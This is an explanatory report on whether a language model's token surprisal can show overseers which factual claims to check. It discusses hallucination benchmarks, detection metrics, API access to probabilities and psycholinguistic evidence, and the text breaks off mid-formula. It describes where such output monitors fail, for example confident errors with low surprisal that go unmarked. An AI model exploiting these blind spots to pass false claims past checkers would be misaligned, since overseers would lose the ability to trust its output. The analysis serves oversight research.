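# Can a language model's surprisal show overseers which of its factual claims to check?

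## What surprisal is, and what an overseer would need from it

A large language model generates text one small piece at a time. Before choosing each piece, it computes a probability for every piece that could come next. Surprisal is a score for the chosen piece, and the less likely the piece was, the higher the score. The model computes these probabilities anyway, so surprisal looks like an aid to fact-checking that takes little extra computation. Software could highlight the surprising words in an answer, and a person with little time could check those first.

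Overseers have little time for each claim because long answers contain so many. In *AgenticFinBench*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) put 230 real financial questions to 18 AI agents, each a language model plus the software that lets it search and calculate. An automated auditor then split every answer into single factual claims. The agents averaged between 28 and 127 claims per answer. The study counted a claim as a hallucination if nothing in the agent's own search record supported it and outside evidence refuted it. Depending on the agent, only 0.03 to 2.38 percent of claims were hallucinations, but 0.9 to 47.0 percent of answers contained at least one.

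The agent with the longest answers made 29,156 claims, of which about 180 were hallucinations, and these appeared in 41.7 percent of its answers. Someone checking by hand would go through about 160 claims for each hallucination they found. The count leaves out errors that an agent copied faithfully from a bad source, so the full number of false claims is higher. *CryptoAnalystBench* (2026), a study of long analyses that AI agents write with many tools, calls checking hundreds of such assertions by hand "prohibitively expensive".

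Some people have to check what a language model writes. *GauntletScore* (2026), a paper on automated fact-checking, describes a rule that the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit proposed in September 2026. The rule would require a human to verify the authorities, quotations and citations in any document prepared with generative AI before it is filed. This report uses "overseer" for any person or program with this kind of job. The overseer decides which parts of a model's output to verify, and wants to know whether surprisal can help.

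### Surprisal and entropy

The pieces a model reads and writes are tokens, each a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Write $w_t$ for the token at position $t$. Its surprisal is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it, in view of all the tokens before it:

$$s_t = -\log_2 p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A token with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each halving of the probability adds another bit, so a probability of 0.25 gives 2 bits. A probability of 0.01 gives about 6.6 bits, and 0.001 gives about 10. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero. Some researchers use the natural logarithm instead, and some report perplexity, which for a single token is one divided by its probability. Neither choice changes how tokens rank.

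Entropy is the average surprisal over all the tokens that could come next, each weighted by its probability:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}) \log_2 p(v \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Entropy can be computed before the model selects a token, whereas surprisal depends on which token it selects.

The sentence "The treaty was signed in Ghent in 1814" illustrates the difference. It refers to the treaty that ended the War of 1812 between the United States and Britain. The probabilities below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

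| Token | Invented probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| signed | 0.125 | 3 bits |
| Ghent | 0.25 | 2 bits |
| 1814 (true) | 0.6 | 0.74 bits |
| 1815 (false) | 0.3 | 1.74 bits |

A model with these probabilities would write the false year in three runs out of ten. When it does, the false "1815" has a lower surprisal than the harmless verb "signed", because the model might as easily have written "concluded" or "agreed", and these synonyms split the probability. An overseer who highlights everything above 2.5 bits marks "signed" and misses the error. Lowering the threshold to 1.5 bits marks the year, but also the verb and the correct city, and no other threshold marks the error alone.

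Entropy does no better here. If the remaining 0.1 of probability at the last position goes to "1813", the entropy there is about 1.3 bits whether the model writes the right year or a wrong one. Entropy can point to a risky position, but it cannot show whether the model chose correctly there.

So neither number is a probability of being right. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), which discusses training methods that reward models for low surprisal or low entropy, makes the same point about surprisal averaged over a whole answer. A low average means the answer was probable under the model. To read it as a chance of being correct, someone has to check the model's calibration by comparing its probabilities with how often it is right.

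### Where the truth of a sentence sits

Most tokens in an answer have little to do with whether it is true. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) found that signs of error inside models are strongest at the "exact answer tokens", which are the tokens that would change whether the answer is correct if they were changed, regardless of the text that follows. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the exact answer is "Hartford". A slightly broader term, "truth-relevant token", also covers text that doesn't answer a single question. It means a token whose replacement by a plausible alternative would change whether the statement is true.

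Such tokens can be rare. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) located the correct answer's wording within each of 232 model-written answers. A token drawn at random from an answer fell inside that wording 3.9 percent of the time. The share is presumably larger in biographies and financial reports, which are dense with names and figures.

The definition depends heavily on the word "plausible". In the Ghent sentence, replacing "signed" with "concluded" keeps the sentence true, but replacing it with "ratified" makes it about a different act, with its own place and date, so whether the verb is truth-relevant depends on which alternatives one admits. Orgad and colleagues gave a language model a few examples, had it pick out the exact answers, and checked its picks by hand against the definition.

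A deeper difficulty is that only whole statements are true or false, so calling one token false means choosing which correction to make. "The treaty was signed in Ghent in 1815" is false, and a reader blames the year because the context shows which treaty is meant. Without that context, changing "Ghent" to "Paris" would correct the sentence just as well, since the powers that defeated Napoleon signed a treaty in Paris in November 1815.

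Researchers who need labels for single words have to make that choice thousands of times. In *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) started with ChatGPT-written biographies that earlier researchers had split into short statements, each with a verdict. The sentence "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia" contains two statements, a true one about the date and a false one about the place. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues applied each verdict to the words it concerned, so "March 9, 1941" counts as true and "Ramos Mejia" as false. This works well when replacing the wrong detail would make the sentence true.

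The wrong part of a claim can also be smaller than a word. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "born in 2002", in which perhaps only the final "02" is wrong. One answer in the financial study reported a toy company's shares as up 16.6 percent for the year when the evidence implied a fall of about 17 percent, so nearly the whole error is in the plus sign.

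Other errors can't be traced to a single token. Obeso and colleagues stress that many false statements assert a false relation between real things. According to one phrase in their data, the US Senate failed to ratify a treaty "due to opposition from" Senator Henry Jackson. The Senate and Jackson are both real, so if the phrase is false, the error is in the causal claim that links them. Their labelling program marked the whole phrase in cases like this. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) instead had language models pick a single error token in each faulty answer, such as "Lyon" given as the capital of France, but the study allowed a margin of three tokens either way when human annotators reviewed the picks.

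Readers' doubts don't always attach to single tokens either. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *U-Lens*, asked 12 people to highlight whatever seemed uncertain in long AI-written texts. They highlighted single dates and terms, but also whole sentences, a paragraph on an unfamiliar subject, and contradictions between sentences. One reader wondered how something observed in 1054 could have been first detected in 1968. That doubt is about how the two dates fit together, and a score attached to tokens can at best direct an overseer to text near such a problem.

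### The premises behind the highlighting

The case for highlighting surprising words rests on four premises that are easy to run together:

- The importance claim: high surprisal marks truth-relevant tokens.
- The error claim: among truth-relevant tokens, the false ones have higher surprisal than the true ones.
- The clearance claim: an overseer can leave text with low surprisal unchecked.
- Overseers who see the marks check better than overseers who do not.

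Suppose only the importance claim were true. Names, dates and figures would be more surprising than the words around them, but a false date would be no more surprising than a correct one. An overseer who followed the marks would skip the padding but still have to verify every fact. This would save some reading, but software that tags names and numbers can do much the same without using any probabilities, so surprisal would add little.

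Surprisal could be useful to overseers if it predicts errors, and there is a decent argument that it does. A model that has seen a fact many times should put most of its probability on the right token, and otherwise it spreads the probability over many tokens. Suppose a model has never seen an obscure painter's birthplace and gives each of fifty towns a probability of 0.02. Whichever town it writes will have a surprisal of about 5.6 bits and will almost certainly be wrong.

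The error claim can hold while the importance claim fails. In the Ghent sentence, the year's surprisal rises from 0.74 to 1.74 bits when the year is false, which fits the error claim, but the verb has higher surprisal than either year. An overseer who had already picked out the names and dates by other means could rank those by surprisal and ignore the verb. But the correct "Ghent", at 2 bits, would still rank above the false "1815". The overseer can't check whether a token is more surprising than the right one would have been in its place, because they never see the right one. They have to compare a year with a city, and some kinds of word are harder to predict than others even when they are true.

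The clearance claim requires even more. Even if false tokens were far more surprising on average, a few could still have almost no surprisal, and an overseer who checked only the marked text would miss those errors. For example, a model that has learned a popular misconception might give the wrong token a probability of 0.9, which is a surprisal of only 0.15 bits.

The clearance claim can also be true for reasons unrelated to surprisal. For one of the agents that Zhou and colleagues audited, 0.06 percent of claims were hallucinations, so an overseer could leave almost any part of its output unchecked, whether chosen by surprisal or at random, and seldom miss a hallucination. To test the clearance claim fairly, an overseer would compare the unmarked text with text picked at random, then judge whether the errors that remain are few enough for the job. Under the Tenth Circuit's proposed rule,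 lawyers would have to verify every citation, so the marks could only help them decide which to check first or check twice.

Automated checkers already depend on something like clearance. *EAVer* (2026) trains a language model to verify long answers. Under its instructions, the checker splits an answer into claims, groups them by subject and rates its confidence in each. If it rates every claim in a group as high, it delivers the verdicts without searching. A single medium or low rating triggers a search for the group. The signal is a stated rating rather than surprisal, but the method also assumes that claims that raise no doubt need no further checking.

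The last premise is about how overseers respond to the marks. Even excellent marks don't help a reader who ignores them, and they can do harm if the reader becomes less careful with everything unmarked. Poor marks might help a little by slowing people down. As Mei and colleagues write, "seeing uncertainty is not the same as managing it." Only experiments with people can settle whether marks help, and they need a comparison group that reads the same text without the marks.

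### Measuring detection on 100 entities

Studies of the error claim mostly work with entities, which are checkable units of text such as names, dates, places and citations. The base rate is the share of false entities before anyone consults a score, so if 15 of 100 entities are false, the base rate is 15 percent. That figure is realistic for the systems of a few years ago. Yeh and colleagues labelled 157 ChatGPT biographies with about 120 entities each, and 15 percent of the entities were false.

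Suppose an overseer marks the 30 entities with the highest surprisal, and 9 of them are false. Precision is the share of marked entities that are false, 9 out of 30, or 30 percent. Recall is the share of false entities that are marked, 9 out of 15, or 60 percent. The false positive rate is the share of true entities that are marked, 21 out of 85, or about 25 percent. The clearance claim depends on the 70 unmarked entities, of which 6, or 8.6 percent, are false. Marking 30 entities at random would catch 4 or 5 of the errors on average and leave 15 percent of the unmarked entities false. The marks in this invented example do better than chance, but not well enough to justify approving the unmarked entities without checking them.

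Changing the threshold to mark more entities tends to raise recall and lower precision. Marking all 100 gives perfect recall, but precision is then 15 percent, the base rate, and the overseer learns nothing about which entities to check. Many papers combine the two measures into F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum. F1 is 0.40 for the 30 marks above and 0.26 for marking everything, so a detector with an F1 near 0.26 on this data has achieved very little.

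To avoid picking a threshold, researchers report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the share of pairs, each made of one false and one true entity, in which the false one has the higher score. The 15 false and 85 true entities make 1,275 pairs, so an AUROC of 0.8 means the false entity scores higher in 1,020 of them, counting each tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

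An AUROC averages over thresholds that no overseer would use, including ones that mark nearly everything. Recall at a fixed false positive rate is closer to how an overseer would use the marks. Obeso and colleagues set the threshold so that it marks 10 percent of the true entities, and report the share of false entities it marks. With 85 true entities, that allows 8 or 9 false alarms. If the same threshold catches 5 of the 15 errors, recall is 33 percent, and the overseer has about 14 entities to check, while the other 10 errors remain unmarked.

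The overseer's workload depends heavily on the base rate of hallucinations, which the AUROC does not reflect. In the long-winded financial agent's output, 0.62 percent of claims were hallucinations. Among 10,000 such claims, the detector with 60 percent recall and a 25 percent false positive rate would mark about 37 of the 62 hallucinations and some 2,500 other claims. Its precision would fall from 30 percent to about 1.5 percent, though it would be no worse than before at distinguishing hallucinations from other claims. As models make fewer errors, the same detector gives the overseer more false alarms for every error found.

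The results also depend on what counts as an item. Yeh and colleagues divided up the entire biography, so words like "he" and "on" count as entities that are not false. A score does better on this test just by being low on function words, which mixes the importance claim into a test of the error claim. Obeso and colleagues scored only the names, dates, citations and similar spans that their labelling program had extracted, which is closer to the question an overseer faces once the padding is set aside.

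### Whose probabilities

A sentence's surprisal depends on which model computes it. Own surprisal comes from the model that wrote the text, and proxy surprisal comes from a different model run on the text afterwards. Obeso and colleagues tested each model on its own answers, while Yeh and colleagues ran 17 other models on text from ChatGPT. For text written by people, a proxy is the only option. *CIG* (2026), a study of how much new information speakers add to a discussion, used Llama-3.2-3B, a small model that anyone can download.

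The two kinds of surprisal can differ in either direction. Suppose the writing model gave the correct year, "1814", a probability of 0.6, but a small proxy that has learned less history gives it 0.05. The proxy's surprisal of 4.3 bits would flag a correct date. If the writing model instead produced "1815", at 0.3, a proxy that has learned more history might give that year 0.01. The proxy's 6.6 bits would then flag an error that the writing model's own 1.74 bits would have missed. The writing model's own surprisal reflects its uncertainty, while high proxy surprisal can come from either the writing model's mistakes or gaps in what the proxy has learned.

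The probabilities an overseer can see often depend on how the model is released. Models with downloadable weights give access to every probability, as *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) points out, but companies that sell access through an API (an interface for other programs) may return few or none. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) found that OpenAI and DeepSeek returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, which makes an entropy computed from them slightly too low.

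Several popular models have returned less than that. An error message in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, says token probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models", meaning models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. In another thread there, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer gets them by turning reasoning off. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread on Google's forum, a user received probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash but none from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash. Anthropic's developer guide says it ignores requests for token probabilities when developers use Claude through OpenAI's software library.

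An overseer can estimate the missing probabilities by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, but this takes many times the compute. Using a proxy model takes less, but the proxy usually has to be an open model. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) found that some closed models return probabilities for the tokens they write but not for text that a user supplies, so they can't be used to measure the surprisal of another model's text.

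## What research on human reading says about predictability, content words and truth

Since 2001, researchers have used surprisal to explain why people read some words more slowly than others. Their results bear on two of the premises behind highlighting. The importance claim gains support if the surprising words are the ones that carry the content, and the error claim gains some if readers react more strongly to false words because those words are less predictable.

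### Surprisal theory and reading times

Surprisal theory holds that the less probable a word is in its context, the more effort it takes to process. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues, 2026) traces the theory to two papers. In 2001 John Hale linked reading times to the probabilities that a parser, a program that works out grammatical structure, gives to the possible structures of an unfinished sentence. In 2008 Roger Levy developed this into an account of how readers allocate limited mental resources. The modern form of the theory holds that difficulty is proportional to surprisal.

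Each halving of a word's probability should therefore add the same amount of reading time, however unlikely the word already was. In one alternative theory, readers guess the next word and lose a fixed amount of time whenever they guess wrong. A one-in-a-thousand word and a one-in-a-million word should then take about equally long to read, because readers would almost never guess either.

Smith and Levy (2013), in *The effect of word predictability on reading time is logarithmic*, compared these predictions on two sets of data. The first contained the eye movements of 10 people reading 51,502 words of British newspaper text. The second contained the reading times of 35 students who read short passages by pressing a button to reveal each word. Smith and Levy estimated each word's probability mainly from the two words before it, using counts from a large collection of British English. They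 then fitted a flexible curve to the reading times, controlling for word length and frequency (how common a word is regardless of context).

Reading time varied with the logarithm of a word's probability, from near-certain words down to one-in-a-million words, as surprisal theory predicts and the guessing account does not. Eye movements slowed at the surprising word and the next one, while button presses slowed only from the next word on. The total delay was nearly the same in both tasks, about 3.75 milliseconds per bit of surprisal. A one-in-a-million word, at about 20 bits, therefore delays a reader about 75 milliseconds more than a certain one.

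Smith and Levy also explain why reading time might depend on the logarithm of a word's probability. Suppose readers process "candy" in fragments, first "can" and then "dy". The word's probability is the product of the fragments' probabilities, while its reading time is the sum of the fragments' times. A logarithm fits this pattern because it turns products into sums. Smith and Levy prove that if words have enough fragments, the time per word is nearly logarithmic even when the time per fragment depends on probability in various other ways.

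A 2021 study by Brothers and Kuperberg, which used carefully constructed sentences, however, found that reading time changed in proportion to a word's probability rather than its logarithm. FORRT's *Word predictability effects are linear, not logarithmic*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists one attempt to repeat that result. That attempt, a 2026 eye-movement study, found a logarithmic effect instead.

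Surprisal also helped predict reading times in the largest comparison across languages, *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages* (Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023). The study used eye-tracking data from 29 to 54 readers per language, who read translations of the same 12 encyclopedia-style articles in languages including English, Russian, Korean, Turkish and Finnish. Wilcox and colleagues predicted reading times from word length and frequency alone, then checked whether adding surprisal improved the predictions on held-out data. With surprisal from a multilingual model, it did in all eleven languages. Each bit of surprisal added 2 to 4 milliseconds to the time readers first spent on a word, and up to 2 milliseconds on the next word. Curves fitted the relationship between surprisal and reading time no better than a straight line.

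Readers also seem to plan ahead. *On the Effect of Anticipation on Reading Times* (Pimentel, Meister and colleagues, 2022) found that entropy, which is fixed before the word appears, helped predict reading times in three of four English datasets, even after accounting for surprisal.

Mandarin Chinese had looked like an exception because two earlier studies found no reliable effect of surprisal. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal in Reading*, trained five Chinese models of different sizes and tested them on the eye movements of people reading a detective novel, news reports and encyclopedia-style passages. Surprisal improved predictions of eye movements for all three kinds of text, at every model size and stage of training.

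The effect is reliable but small. In the news reports, the correlation between surprisal and the time readers first spent on a word never exceeded 0.09. In all three Chinese datasets, that time averaged 221 to 249 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of more than 110. With that much variation, researchers have to average over thousands of words to detect an effect of a few milliseconds per bit. Surprisal is therefore far better at predicting how a large group will read a long text than whether one reader will pause at one name.

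### Content words, frequency and length

The importance claim needs surprisal to be higher on content words, which are nouns, main verbs, adjectives, adverbs and numbers, than on function words such as "the" and "of". *Content Reduction, Surprisal and Information Density Estimation for Long Documents* (2023) states this as a general rule: grammatical words carry less information, while nouns and verbs carry more. To see how much of the difference comes from frequency, it helps to split surprisal into two parts:

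$$-\log_2 p(w \mid \text{context}) = -\log_2 p(w) - \log_2 \frac{p(w \mid \text{context})}{p(w)}$$

A word's surprisal has two parts. The first depends only on how common the word is, and the second subtracts whatever help the context gives. Suppose "the" makes up one word in 20 and "treaty" one in 50,000. Without context, "the" has a surprisal of 4.3 bits and "treaty" 15.6. The context would have to make "treaty" 2,500 times as likely as usual to bring its surprisal down to 4.3 bits. Content words therefore start with much higher surprisal than words like "the", and only a very helpful context removes the difference. They also tend to be longer, which slows readers for reasons unrelated to probability.

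Smith and Levy controlled for word frequency and length, as did Wilcox and colleagues, and in both studies surprisal still predicted reading time. So surprisal isn't merely an indirect measure of how rare and long a word is. But Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, cite earlier work in which frequency alone explained much of surprisal's effect on reading time. They also compared the average time readers spent on 2,449 English words with statistics from six large text collections. A word's overall frequency and its probability given only the previous word correlated best with reading time. Statistics based on sequences of three or more words correlated less well.

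Michaelov and Levy suggest that timing explains this. The eyes usually leave a word in under 250 milliseconds, and the decision to move comes even earlier. That leaves too little time for a full understanding of the preceding text to affect how long a reader stays on the average word. If they are right, the time a reader spends on a word in the first pass depends little on whether the statement is true.

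This limits how much reading times can support the importance claim, because part of what they show is only that names and rare nouns are less common than the filler words around them, which a list of word frequencies would also show.

Some function words are also surprising even though no factual claim depends on them. Smith and Levy describe an experiment with two sentences that report the same event: "a performer who had really impressed the audience bowed" and "a performer bowed who had really impressed the audience". Readers took longer over "who" in the second, where the grammar makes it less likely.

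Some of the words an overseer cares about most, including dates, figures and many unusual names, are missing from the evidence. Smith and Levy excluded words that contained numerals, stood next to punctuation or did not appear in their British English corpus.

The evidence that surprisal predicts reading effort is strong. These studies show that people spend more time on less predictable words, and that those words are often content words. This supports the importance claim only moderately at best, because none of the studies marked which words would change the truth of a sentence.

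### Why larger models resemble human readers less

Among small language models, better models give better estimates of what readers expect, but beyond a certain size, models often predict reading times less well. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, tested 17 models from three families (GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT), with between 124 million and 66 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They compared each model's surprisal with button-press times from 181 people reading stories, and with the newspaper eye movements that Smith and Levy had used. In every family, the smallest model's surprisal predicted reading times best, and each larger model did worse than the one before.

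Oh and Schuler then looked for the words responsible. Named entities contributed most in every combination of dataset and model family. Readers spent longer on names than the models' surprisal predicted, and this gap grew with model size. Other nouns and adjectives showed the same pattern. Average surprisal on these words was typically more than 2 bits lower in the largest model than in the smallest, a bigger drop than across the text as a whole. The difference was less than 1 bit for modal verbs such as "could".

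Oh and Schuler give the example of "Elvis Presley". After "Elvis", a language model gives "Presley" a high probability, and larger models give it an even higher one. But people take longer to read a famous name than a phrase like "a singer", apparently because the name brings many associations to mind.

The same problem occurs with rare words in general. *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size, Training Data* (2024) examined four model families on four datasets and found the mismatch with human readers strongest on the least frequent words. Larger models learn, late in training, to predict those words more accurately than human readers do. Their training data contains billions of words, including names and technical terms that most people have never seen.

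In *Reverse-Engineering the Reader*, Kiegeland, Wilcox and colleagues (2024) adjusted GPT-2 models so that their surprisal matched human reading times more closely, but the models became worse at predicting the next word.

The pattern has exceptions. In the Chinese detective novel that Zhu and colleagues used, surprisal from the largest model improved predictions of total reading time about twice as much as surprisal from the smallest. In the encyclopedia passages, the largest model's surprisal helped less than a third as much as the smallest's, and in the news reports, a middle-sized model's helped most. Zhu and colleagues could not explain why the results differed between texts.

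A more direct way to compare models with people is to have both complete sentences. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues used a collection of human completions for 3,085 sentences, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a", which people completed with "hive", "swarm" or "nest". They compared the share of people who gave each word with the probabilities from three small models. The best correlation was 0.45. Agreement was weaker for improbable words, the ones that highlighting by surprisal would pick out. This may be partly because so few people had offered them.

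A strong model's surprisal is a poor guide to what a human reader would question. It will often be low on a name that would make a person stop because they don't recognize it. That can be useful, since a person who stops at every unfamiliar name will waste time on correct ones. But the low surprisal of "Presley" after "Elvis" shows only that the two words often occur together. It would be about as low in a sentence that credited Presley with someone else's song.

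The importance claim also seems to weaken as models improve. In Oh and Schuler's results, surprisal falls by more than 2 bits for nouns but by less than 1 bit for modal verbs, which narrows the gap between content and function words. The models they tested are weak by current standards, so the gap may have narrowed further since.

### Truth and the N400

Reading-time studies mostly use ordinary published text and don't compare true statements with false ones, but experiments on brain responses do. In these experiments, electrodes on the scalp record brain activity while a person reads words one at a time on a screen. The N400 is a negative voltage that begins about 250 milliseconds after a word appears and peaks at around 400. *Category Mistakes Electrified*, a paper on sentences that combine incompatible ideas, gives the example "He spread the warm bread with", where ending with "socks"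 produces a much larger N400 than ending with "butter". Most words produce some N400, and *Regression analyses of event-related brain potentials dissociate general reading experience and domain-specific* reports that a helpful sentence, a common word or knowing who is speaking makes it smaller. Many of the same things lower a word's surprisal.

Hagoort, Hald and colleagues (2004), in *Integration of Word Meaning and World Knowledge in Language Comprehension*, tested whether the N400 also responds to falsehood. Dutch trains are yellow, and participants read that they were yellow, white or sour. "White" makes sense but is false, while trains can't be sour. According to *Investigating the Comprehension of Negated Sentences Employing World Knowledge*, "white" produced a larger N400 than "yellow", and "sour" produced the largest. Hagoort and colleagues concluded that readers combine word meanings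 and world knowledge in parallel. A later experiment, *From literal meaning to veracity in two hundred milliseconds*, disputes the timing, because the brain responded to nonsense before it responded to falsehood. In both experiments, a false word that made sense produced a larger N400 than a true one.

The response to "white" could come from the falsehood or from the unexpected word, because people who describe Dutch trains presumably write "yellow" more often. The result therefore supports the error claim less than it seems to. To separate the two explanations, researchers need sentences in which the expected word is the false one, which they can write using negation.

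Fischler and colleagues ran such an experiment in 1983. Participants judged whether sentences like "A robin is a bird" and "A robin is not a tree" were true. False endings produced the larger N400 in sentences without "not", but true endings did in sentences with it. *Dogs Cannot Bark*, a later study of negation, reports that "tree" still produced a larger N400 than "bird" after "not", although "A robin is not a tree" is true and "A robin is not a bird" is false. The brain's early response reflected the association between robins and birds, regardless of the "not". Language models have also had trouble with negation.

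Nieuwland and Kuperberg (2008), in *When the Truth Is Not Too Hard to Handle*, suspected that the sentences were at fault, since hardly anyone would say that a robin is not a tree when nobody thinks it is one. They wrote hundreds of sentences, each in four versions (with or without negation, and with a word that made it true or false), and had 30 students rate each for truth and for how natural it would be in conversation. From these they chose 120 sets in which the true negated version sounded natural and 120 in which it sounded odd. They then recorded brain responses from another group of students, who only read for understanding, and analysed data from 24 of them.

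The table shows one example of each negated type. The ratings run from 1 to 5 and are averages over all sentences of that type. The last column compares the N400 with the N400 for true sentences without negation.

| Negated sentence | Truth | Naturalness | N400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very dangerous | 4.52 | 3.90 | Similar |
| With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very safe | 1.39 | 1.36 | Larger |
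| Bulletproof vests aren't very dangerous | 4.77 | 1.93 | Larger |
| Bulletproof vests aren't very safe | 1.25 | 1.26 | Larger |

In the natural sentences, false words produced a larger N400 than true ones, and adding "not" did not change the size of this effect. In the odd sentences, true and false words after "not" produced similar responses. "Bulletproof vests aren't very dangerous" is true but too obvious to be worth saying. Nieuwland and Kuperberg point out that a reader who sees "Bulletproof vests aren't very" would more likely expect "comfortable" or "cheap".

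Not all later work agrees with Nieuwland and Kuperberg. In *Informative Use of Negation*, participants guessed the meanings of invented words, so that "not" told them something they needed to know, and the N400 still didn't reflect the negation. But if Nieuwland and Kuperberg are right, the N400 depends on what a sensible speaker would be likely to say at that point. That depends partly on truth, because people mostly say true things, and partly on whether the speaker has a reason to say them. Smith and Levy make the related point that writers leave out what is obvious from context, so a sentence that states an obvious fact can be hard to predict. A model trained on human writing should therefore assign high surprisal to some true statements just because people rarely make them.

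### The Moses illusion

Readers can also miss a falsehood altogether if the false word fits well enough. Asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?", many people answer "two", although they know that Noah built the ark. The psychologists Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson described this effect, now called the Moses illusion, in 1981. It depends on the similarity between Moses and Noah, both Old Testament figures whose stories involve water and divine commands. When the question names Richard Nixon instead, people notice the error at once.

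The errors an overseer most needs to find are often like the one in the Moses illusion. A language model that gets a treaty's date wrong will usually give a nearby year, and one that misattributes a discovery will name another scientist in the field. Readers are likely to miss these errors because the wrong words fit their context. A model's surprisal may be higher for "Moses" than for "Noah", but the illusion isn't evidence of this because it concerns people's reactions. It does show that an overseer can't count on ordinary reading to catch unmarked errors, which makes the clearance claim riskier to rely on.

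The brain-response experiments give the error claim only limited support. They compare a true and a false word in the same place in the same sentence, such as "yellow" and "white", and in natural sentences the false word tends to produce the stronger response. An overseer can't make that comparison because they never see the true word. The research on reading moderately supports the importance claim, but it doesn't show whether marks help, because none of the readers saw marked text.

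## Why harmless words can be surprising

In the Ghent sentence, the harmless verb "signed" has a higher surprisal than the false year. This can easily happen with real models too, because surprisal combines several kinds of choice at each position into one number, and only one of them concerns the facts.

### What goes into a word's surprisal

*Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model writing about someone's education. The model may be unsure whether to give the year of graduation or the field of study next. If it gives the field, it may be unsure whether to write "art" or "painting", which may both be correct. It may also have learned too little about the person to favour painting over acting or sculpture. Only this last uncertainty bears on whether the text is true,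 since a biography can give the same details in a different order or in different words and be just as accurate.

These choices form a chain of conditional probabilities. Write $c$ for the text so far, $T$ for the kind of detail a word gives, $M$ for its meaning and $w$ for the word itself. If every word has one meaning here, and every meaning belongs to one kind of detail, then

$$p(w \mid c) = p(T \mid c) \times p(M \mid T, c) \times p(w \mid M, c)$$

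The probability of a claim as worded is the product of the probabilities of mentioning this kind of detail, giving this version of it, and choosing this wording. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of that product, so each factor adds its own share, but only the second bears on whether the claim is true.

"Signed" had a probability of 0.125, which is a surprisal of 3 bits. Suppose that "signed", "concluded", "agreed" and similar verbs have a total probability of 0.30 after "The treaty was", and that verbs that contradict them, such as "rejected", have 0.02. The other 0.68 goes to words that start a different remark, such as "unpopular". The probability of addressing whether the treaty was signed is then 0.32, which contributes 1.64 bits. Saying that it was signed, rather than that it wasn't, adds 0.09 bits (0.30 out of 0.32), and picking "signed" from among its synonyms adds 1.26 (0.125 out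 of 0.30). Nearly all of the 3 bits therefore come from the choice of which remark to make and how to word it.

### Competition between wordings

Researchers encountered the synonym problem when they used language models to answer multiple-choice questions by picking the most probable option. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of choosing what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with the options a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model may put most of its probability on "bathtub", a good answer that isn't an option. That leaves little probability for "whirlpool bath", so the model can pick "puddle" instead. GPT-3 also ranked "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranked "Canada" above "U.S. of A."

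Different wordings of the same fact split the probability, which Holtzman and colleagues call surface form competition. If a fact has $n$ equally likely wordings, whichever one the model writes carries an extra $\log_2 n$ bits of surprisal. With eight wordings that is 3 bits, even if the model is certain of the fact. Code has the same problem, since a programmer can give a function almost any name.

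As a remedy, Holtzman and colleagues divided each option's probability by its probability after a neutral prompt:

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{p(y \mid \text{question})}{p(y \mid \text{neutral prompt})}$$

When a question ends in "because", the neutral prompt is just the word "because". An unusual phrase like "whirlpool bath" is improbable after both the question and the neutral prompt, so dividing the first probability by the second cancels much of its disadvantage. This raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 33.2 to 58.0 percent on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, but lowered it from 73.5 to 63.3 percent on the easier half of ARC, another such set.

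*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures competition between an option's wordings as the total probability of all its wordings minus the probability of the listed one. For "signed", that would be 0.30 minus 0.125, or 0.175. According to the paper, competition can't change the model's pick whenever the unlisted strings together have less probability than the gap between the top two options.

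That doesn't help an overseer much, because highlighting compares words in different positions, such as a verb and a date, rather than options for one position. If the verb has a few synonyms, its surprisal can rise above the date's without any change in what the model would answer to any question.

### Claim-conditioned probability

Fadeeva and colleagues designed a score to isolate the middle factor, $p(M \mid T, c)$. They call it claim-conditioned probability (CCP). It uses a second program, a natural language inference (NLI) model, which judges whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The procedure takes the likeliest alternatives to a word and substitutes each one in turn. The NLI model then compares each new version of the claim, up to that word, with the original. An alternative agrees with the original word if the new version entails the original claim. The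 score is

$$\text{CCP}(w) = \frac{\text{total probability of agreeing words}}{\text{total probability of agreeing and contradicting words}}$$

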